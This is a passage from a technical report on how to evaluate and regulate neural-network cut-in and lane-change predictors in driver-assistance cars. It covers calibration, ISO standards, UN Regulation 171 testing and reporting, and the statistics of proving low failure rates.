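These calculations hold only if the probabilities are calibrated. In an earlier example, an 80% probability from a network trained on balanced classes fell to about 8% after correction. Without the correction, the car would brake hard, because 80% is far above the 29% threshold. With the invented harm values, braking hard when the probability is 8% prevents 4 units of harm on average and causes about 18. Both studies by Wang's group trained their manoeuvre predictors on equal numbers of the three classes, so their probabilities need this correction before use in real traffic.

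None of these studies chose its threshold by weighing the harm of a missed crash against the harm of a false alarm. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Wang, Li and colleagues used 5% and left the choice of a suitable value to future research. If their probabilities were calibrated, that threshold would imply that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *Dual Stress* sets its thresholds by applying a 10% rule to harmless driving, which limits false alarms but doesn't account for how harmful a miss is.

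### The supervising driver as a backup

Manufacturers can argue that a wrong prediction does little harm because the driver is watching. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems also relies on the driver's attention, since it requires the driver to monitor the road and the system at all times.

The near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied partly support the argument. The human drivers avoided a collision in all 38, including the 24 that would otherwise have ended in a crash. In 63% of the events, they began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, so attentive drivers evidently notice the drift and respond before the car crosses the line.

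But the selection of events favored attentive drivers. The study left out events involving distraction, and the original recordings mostly contain near-crashes in which the driver braked or swerved hard, so drivers who noticed nothing are largely missing. Distraction contributed to 6.3% of the 685 cut-in events from which the team drew its sample. Olleja and colleagues cite a study of ordinary driving in the same collection that found visually distracting tasks at least twice as often, or about one time in eight.

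The drivers were also controlling the speed themselves, whereas a supervising driver has to notice the other car and then realise that the system isn't going to brake. With the fixed-delay model's reaction time of 1.15 seconds, counted from the moment the car enters, the driver in the 20-metre example needs to brake at 3.3 m/s². When the system nearly always brakes in time, it is reasonable for the driver to wait first to see whether it will. Waiting half a second raises the required braking to 5.6 m/s². Waiting a full second raises it to 16.7 m/s², and a collision is unavoidable.

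In American road tests by Mattas and colleagues, the test driver let the system go ahead with the lane change that the team rated a hard challenge for the car behind. The team takes this as a sign that drivers may rely too much on the system. The evidence is weak because the experiment was meant to create tight gaps and the people in both cars knew about it. In the few cases where a driver took over during an assisted lane change, the team found no safety reason in the videos and suspects the drivers were impatient.

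Drivers can correct some errors more easily than others. An unsafe lane change usually starts with the indicator and a slow drift, so the driver has a few seconds to cancel it. If a false alarm makes the car brake at 3 m/s², the car loses about 12 km/h before a driver with a reaction time of 1.15 seconds can press the accelerator, and by then the car behind has already had to respond.

Multiplying the system's failure rate by the driver's can understate the risk, because it assumes that drivers look away equally often however well the system performs. UNECE expects drivers to supervise less closely as a system gets better. Suppose the system misses one dangerous cut-in in 20. Both fail in one dangerous cut-in in 160 if drivers look away one time in eight, but in one in 40 if drivers trust the system and look away half the time, not counting drivers who are watching but react too late.

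## The evidence needed for approval and after sale

A manufacturer that relies on a predictor, a safety check and a supervising driver has to show that together they are safe enough. ISO standards describe how to build the safety argument, and in Europe an authority has to accept it before the car goes on sale. The standards don't set a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate for a lane-change predictor, so engineers have to choose their own.

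### Faults, wrong predictions and training data

ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by faults, such as a broken radar or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, 1 to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). A total of 7 gives safety level A, and a total of 10 gives level D, the strictest.

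Suppose a fault could make the assisted car brake fully on a motorway. If the hazard has the highest rating on all three scales, it is at level D, where the target for random hardware failures is below one per 100 million hours of operation. If a separate limiter keeps unwanted braking weak enough for the driver behind to handle easily, the third rating falls to 1, the total to 8 and the level to B.

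A network that predicts "keep lane" just before a cut-in usually has no fault in this sense, because the chips work and the code does what its programmers intended. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" and traces the harm to a weakness in the function and a condition that triggers it. For a cut-in predictor, the weakness could be that it depends on seeing the slow vehicle ahead of the target vehicle, and the trigger could be a truck that hides the slow vehicle. The accuracy that networks lost between Germany and Hong Kong is also a weakness of this type, triggered by the change of country.

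Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then improve the function or restrict where it works. They search for unknown hazardous ones with long drives and randomly varied simulations. They must also decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, for example at most one needless hard braking in a set number of hours.

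ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a type of specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard, adds requirements for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Under it, engineers list what the training and test data must contain, check the data against the list, and repeat the check when the data or the roads change. If a cut-in predictor meant for all weather, day and night, were trained only on highD, its data would fail the check because highD has no rain or night driving.

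The ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems, mentions ISO 26262 only in its annex on simulation, as the source of a method for rating how critical a tool is. But in the audit that UNECE prescribes, the manufacturer has to analyse both faults and situations in which a fault-free system misjudges its surroundings.

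### The audit

Regulation 171 has been in force since 22 September 2024. Approval is based on an audit of the manufacturer's documents and processes, physical tests and monitoring after sale. Simulation is optional, but a manufacturer that uses it has to compare the simulated results with physical tests, estimate the uncertainty and add a safety margin that reflects it.

The wording of each requirement determines how strictly an authority applies it. If the system "shall" do something, one failure in the assessment breaks the rule. If it "shall aim to" do it, UNECE accepts that it will sometimes fail, and if it "shall be designed to" do it, the authority mainly judges the design. The requirement to avoid a detected collision uses "shall aim to", while the requirement to leave enough room for a car approaching in the next lane uses "shall be designed to". If the system fails a test of either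 kind of requirement, the manufacturer must explain why it is still free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it poses no more risk than a manually driven vehicle would in comparable situations.

The manufacturer also has to list every input and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. This is easy for a rule such as "brake if the time to collision is below 2 seconds", but much harder for a network with data on 20 surrounding vehicles, where the effect of one vehicle's speed depends on the positions of the others. Tests that remove or change one input at a time describe these effects only partly, but they can reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as the position along one filmed stretch of road.

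To check the response to faults, the authority simulates a failure in at least one component. It doesn't simulate several at once.

### Two cut-ins on a test track

The regulation describes two cut-in tests. In the table, the speeds and the time to collision come from UNECE, and the other values are calculations that assume constant speeds and brakes that work instantly.

| | Low-speed test | Motorway test |
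|---|---|---|
| Assisted car | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Car cutting in | 10 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Time to collision when the lane change ends | 0 s | 1.5 s |
| Duration of the lane change | about 5 s | about 3 s |
| Deceleration needed if braking starts with the drift | 1.1 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| ... halfway through the lane change | 2.2 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| ... at the end of the lane change | too late | 4.6 m/s² |

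In the low-speed test, a system that waits for the other car to settle in the lane will hit it. In the motorway test, such a system could just avoid a collision by braking at 4.6 m/s², but a half-second delay raises the braking needed to 6.9 m/s². Both tests therefore favour a system that detects the drift. They involve only two cars, so they don't show whether a predictor can use the surrounding traffic to forecast a lane change before the drift begins. Neither base test includes a car that drifts towards the marking and then stays in its lane, so a system that brakes at every small sideways movement could pass both. The authority may add such a test, and must vary the speeds, timing and vehicle type in any case.

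The manufacturer declares in advance whether its system can avoid the collision, separately for braking of up to 5 m/s² and for harder braking, and the test checks these declarations. The regulation seems to allow a system that can't handle one of these cut-ins, provided that the manufacturer has said so and the driver can cope.

Each base test runs twice, with a third run if one of the two fails, and two successes are enough. If the system succeeds in a share p of all runs, it passes with a probability of

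p² × (3 − 2p)

If a system must succeed in at least two of three independent runs to pass a test, one that succeeds in 90% of runs will pass the test 97% of the time. A system that succeeds in 70% of runs will still pass 78% of the time, and one that succeeds in half of them will pass 50% of the time.

To guard against this, the manufacturer must also supply evidence that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The regulation doesn't set the number of runs, which strongly affects how reliable that evidence is. Nine successes in ten runs meet the 90% criterion, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. Showing a 90% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure.

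After the track tests, the authority drives the car, or watches others drive it, on public roads in at least one country where the system will operate. It chooses the route and conditions, which should include tight bends, changing speed limits and other situations near the system's limits. These drives rightly exclude safety-critical scenarios, so they provide little evidence of how the system handles dangerous cut-ins.

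### Room for the car behind

Regulation 171 requires the same minimum distance to a car approaching in the new lane as Regulation 79, the rule used in the French motorway test, if the system has tracked that car's full width for at least one second beforehand. Otherwise the minimum distance is longer, because the calculation allows the approaching driver 1.4 seconds to react instead of 0.4.

Under Regulation 171, as under Regulation 157, a system that detects no car behind it must assume there is one at the edge of its rear sensor range, but need only assume that this car is driving at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. An assisted car at 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h therefore needs sensors that reach 50 metres back. On a German motorway without a speed limit, an approaching car might be doing 180 km/h. If it were just beyond those 50 metres when the lane change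 began, its driver would have to brake at about 7.8 m/s² to avoid a collision, more than twice the 3 m/s² that the rule allows. Regulation 171 relies on the assisted car's driver to look in the mirror.

The indicator must normally flash for at least 3 seconds before the tyre reaches the lane marking. A network like SwapTransformer, which can make 50 predictions a second, can make 150 in that time. The engineers have to decide whether a later "keep lane" prediction cancels the manoeuvre. Volkswagen's controller apparently didn't allow cancellation.

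A lane change that the system proposes must also have a justifiable reason, which must still exist when the car begins to change lanes. A network that outputs only "change left" with a probability does not output a reason, so engineers need a second check, such as whether there is still a slower vehicle ahead.

### Lane changes that the car starts itself

The original regulation set only general conditions for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. The system could start one only if it had not detected that the driver was disengaged, and it had to inform the driver at least 3 seconds ahead where possible. Amendments have since added specific rules, which the working parties have kept extending.

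| Text | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | Leaves the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres open | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series of amendments | Adds those rules, and lets systems omit requests to hold the wheel | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
| Amendment to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres | Prevents misreading, and adds guidance on sharing information about incidents | Adopted by 41 votes to 0 |
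| 02 series of amendments | Extends hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, and improves driver monitoring | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Supplement 2 to the 01 series | Covers "highway-like" roads and the repeatability of non-rule-based algorithms | Sent to a vote in November 2026 |

The description of the 01 series comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, and the date comes from an official United Nations notice (2025). According to the notice, the UN notifies the countries that apply the regulation after the vote, and the amendments become binding if six months pass without objections. The change in the third row seems to concern the original version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it is meant to remove any suggestion that a system approved under that version may start manoeuvres by itself.

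GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the committee vote on the 02 series. If the six-month period runs as it did for the 01 series, the new rules will become binding around the turn of the year.

At the January 2026 session of the UN working party on automated vehicles, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring. But he warned that the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). This matters because approval relies on the driver to catch wrong predictions, while each extension gives the driver less to do.

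At the same session, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked much the same. The chair of the task force replied that each new series adds use cases rather than correcting safety problems. The chair of the working party said he would welcome safety data from all delegations. So the countries were extending the rules before they had much field evidence on the versions already in force.

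The text on repeatability appears in a proposal of April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises it as a clarification of the testing requirements and of "non-rule-based algorithm repeatability". A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, but two runs on a track never produce the same input. If the other car starts 10 centimetres further to the left, the predicted probability of a cut-in may rise from 39% to 41%, and a car that brakes at 40% will brake in only one of the runs. Engineers can calculate where a rule's thresholds lie and test on both sides of them, but a network's boundary depends on all the inputs together, and only many slightly different runs will locate it. Two or three runs are therefore a weak test of such a system, however the final text defines repeatability.

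The working party amended the proposal in May 2026 and sent it on for the November vote. Even if the vote succeeded, the supplement can't bind anyone before about May 2027 because of the six-month period.

### What manufacturers have to report after sale

A manufacturer with an approved system has to tell the authority "as soon as practical" about any safety-critical occurrence it learns of. A safety-critical occurrence is a collision that injured someone badly enough to need medical help, or set off the car's airbags or similar protection, when the system was on at the time or within the 5 seconds before. The manufacturer then investigates and, if the system was a likely cause, tells the authority what it will change.

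It must also report each year the number of equipped cars, the distance driven with the system active, and the numbers of these occurrences, system shutdowns, and cases in which the car had to respond to an unavailable driver.

The list of safety-critical occurrences doesn't include missed cut-ins that the driver corrected, or needless braking. If a false alarm makes the assisted car brake and the car behind hits it at low speed, that collision isn't included either, as long as nobody needs medical help and no airbag goes off. A predictor could cause hundreds of such events without any of them appearing in the annual figures. UNECE lets the authority and the manufacturer agree on additional data, and for a system that relies on predictions, the obvious additions are driver interventions and hard braking.

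The approved software carries an identification number, and the manufacturer must tell the authority about changes to the approved type. The authority can then accept the change or require more tests. A retrained network may behave differently from the old one in situations where nobody intended a change, so a better average score does not justify skipping the tests.

### The United States and China

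In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no authority approves a driver-assistance system before sale. No federal standard specifies how such a system should respond to a cut-in or choose a lane. NHTSA can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not prevent misuse. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

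China has issued a mandatory national standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted driving. According to People's Daily Online's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it sets requirements for the functions themselves, data recording, manufacturers' safety processes and user training. The standard will affect many drivers, since 70% of new passenger cars in China have combined driver assistance and more than 30% have navigation-assisted driving.

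### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5% chance solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

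Even if all 50 of SwapTransformer's test episodes at one traffic density had been free of collisions, the true collision rate could still have been about 6% per episode. The Delft risk measure in the previous section missed none of 85 simulated crashes, but its true miss rate could be as high as 3.5%.

For a lane-change system, the target might be fewer than one unsafe lane change in 100,000. If a trial fails, more trials are needed to show that the system meets the target.

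| Unsafe lane changes observed | Lane changes needed to show fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

Vehicles in highD changed lanes about 25 times per hour of driving. At that rate, 300,000 lane changes would take 12,000 hours, or five months for ten cars driving eight hours a day. A large manufacturer could do that, but the count applies to only one version of the software. If the engineers retrain the network in the fourth month, they can't simply add the old trials to the new ones.

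Test drives cannot practically cover enough miles to measure rarer harms such as deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same formula gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

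The formula also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Fifty laps of one simulated track with the same kinds of driver are not 50 independent samples of motorway traffic, and 300,000 lane changes recorded in sunny weather in California don't bound the failure rate on a wet evening in Hamburg.

### Testing the hard cases on purpose

Most lane changes are uneventful, so engineers can save time by testing the difficult ones directly. For example, a fast car might be approaching in the next lane in 1% of lane changes, and the system might be unsafe only in those. It could then fail in up to one in 1,000 of them and still keep unsafe lane changes to one in 100,000 overall. By the same formula, 3,000 difficult trials without a failure are enough, a hundredth of the original number.

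The saving depends on failures occurring only in difficult lane changes. If the system also fails once in 50,000 ordinary lane changes, the overall failure rate is already about 2 in 100,000, and the 3,000 difficult trials would not reveal it. This is a realistic concern. In the French test by Cellina and colleagues, all six lane changes that left too little room happened at small speed differences, which a test designer might well have classed as easy.

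The bound on the overall failure rate also depends on the estimate that 1% of lane changes are difficult. If they are twice as common on the roads where customers drive, the bound doubles. Estimates of rare events are often that uncertain. For example, five dangerous cut-ins observed in 50,000 km are consistent with a true frequency twice as high.

Within the difficult class, the trials should be drawn at random from situations that occur on the road. Repeating one cut-in 3,000 times, with a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 30 km/h, gives evidence only about that cut-in. The gap, the speeds, the sideways speed and the type of vehicle all have to vary together as they do in traffic.

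Engineers can also test the hardest cases more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. They weight each result by the case's share of real traffic divided by its share of the tests. If very short gaps make up 1% of real cut-ins and half of the tests, each failure in those tests counts as 0.02 of a failure. The corrected failure rate can be unreliable when engineers test a case too little. If a case makes up 1% of traffic but only 0.01% of the tests, a single failure counts as 100, and the absence of such failures may just be luck.

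Running thousands of trials usually requires simulation, which adds the assumption that simulated sensors fail and simulated drivers react as real ones do. A simulator that gives the network perfect positions can't reproduce a failure to detect a hidden truck. The comparison with track tests that UNECE requires is therefore essential, and it should include runs in which the system failed, because agreement on easy successes is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

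### Evidence from the road

Crash data show little sign so far that partial automation makes driving safer. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on Nissan and BMW models with systems combining adaptive cruise control and lane centering. It found no convincing evidence that these systems prevented crashes, although automatic emergency braking does reduce rear-end collisions. The cars were from the 2010s, and the data cover the whole package of features, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a good cut-in predictor would help. But a manufacturer can't claim a safety benefit just because a system is on the market.

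The crash reports that NHTSA collects are even harder to interpret. They don't include the distance driven with each system, so a manufacturer with many reported crashes may have more cars on the road, or cars that record crashes better. Drivers also use the systems mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per kilometre anyway.

Independent tests are more informative about cut-ins. In 2025 AAA, the American motoring association, drove five cars with such systems in heavy traffic around Los Angeles. The systems responded inadequately to a vehicle cutting in about once every nine miles, and the test driver stepped in on about nine out of ten of those occasions. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, because a careful driver brakes without waiting to see whether the system will. But even if half of them were, the rate would be high for an everyday manoeuvre. Euro NCAP,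 the European consumer test programme, also includes a cut-in when it grades motorway assistance, but a few runs on a track can't measure a failure rate.

At least one manufacturer has sold a system that forecasts cut-ins. In January 2015 Honda announced Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control for the European CR-V. It used a camera and a radar to estimate, from the relations between several vehicles, whether one of them was about to cut in, which Honda said it could do up to five seconds ahead. It braked lightly at first and showed the driver an icon to explain why, then braked harder if necessary. This graded response is supported by the calculation in the previous section. The announcement gave no rates of missed cut-ins or false alarms, and there seems to be no public crash study that isolates the effect of the prediction. Honda's system is therefore good evidence that cut-in prediction can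 work in a production car, but it doesn't show how much harm the prediction prevents.

### A checklist of evidence

The order matters, because a failure at one step makes the later and more expensive ones pointless.

1. **Limits and definitions.** State the roads, speeds and weather in which the system will work. Define an unsafe lane change, a missed cut-in and a needless braking in numbers, and set the highest acceptable rate of each before any test.
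2. **Data.** Compare the recordings with those limits and list what is missing. Report the labelling rule and the measurement errors, and keep whole sites out of the training data.
3. **Scores against simple rules.** Report recall by time to lane change, false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, and the speed error of every predicted step. Compare them with a drift rule and with constant speed or acceleration.
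4. **Probabilities.** Correct them for the real share of lane changes, then measure the calibration on continuous driving, above all near the thresholds at which the car acts.
5. **New places and real sensors.** Test without retraining on other sites and in every country of sale, with the car's own sensors and with hidden vehicles.
6. **Driving in simulation.** Use traffic that reacts, and include many cars that drift and then stay in their lane. Run the same scenes without the predictor. Report collisions, hard braking by the cars behind and refused commands, over several training runs.
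7. **The safety check alone.** Feed it deliberately wrong commands, such as "change left" with a car alongside, and count how many get through. The predictor's own errors are too rare to test it properly.
8. **Track tests.** Repeat each cut-in with small variations until the number of runs supports the declared success rate. Twenty-nine clean runs are the minimum for 90%.
9. **Silent operation on the road.** Let the predictor run in ordinary cars without controlling them, and compare its output with what happened. This is the cheapest way to measure misses and false alarms at their true frequency, though it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the braking.
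10. **Supervised use.** Measure how quickly ordinary drivers, not test drivers, notice and correct a missed cut-in after weeks of using the system.
11. **Monitoring after sale.** Record driver interventions, needless braking and near-crashes as well as injuries, together with the distance driven. Set the rate at which the function will be switched off, and go back to step 3 whenever the network is retrained.
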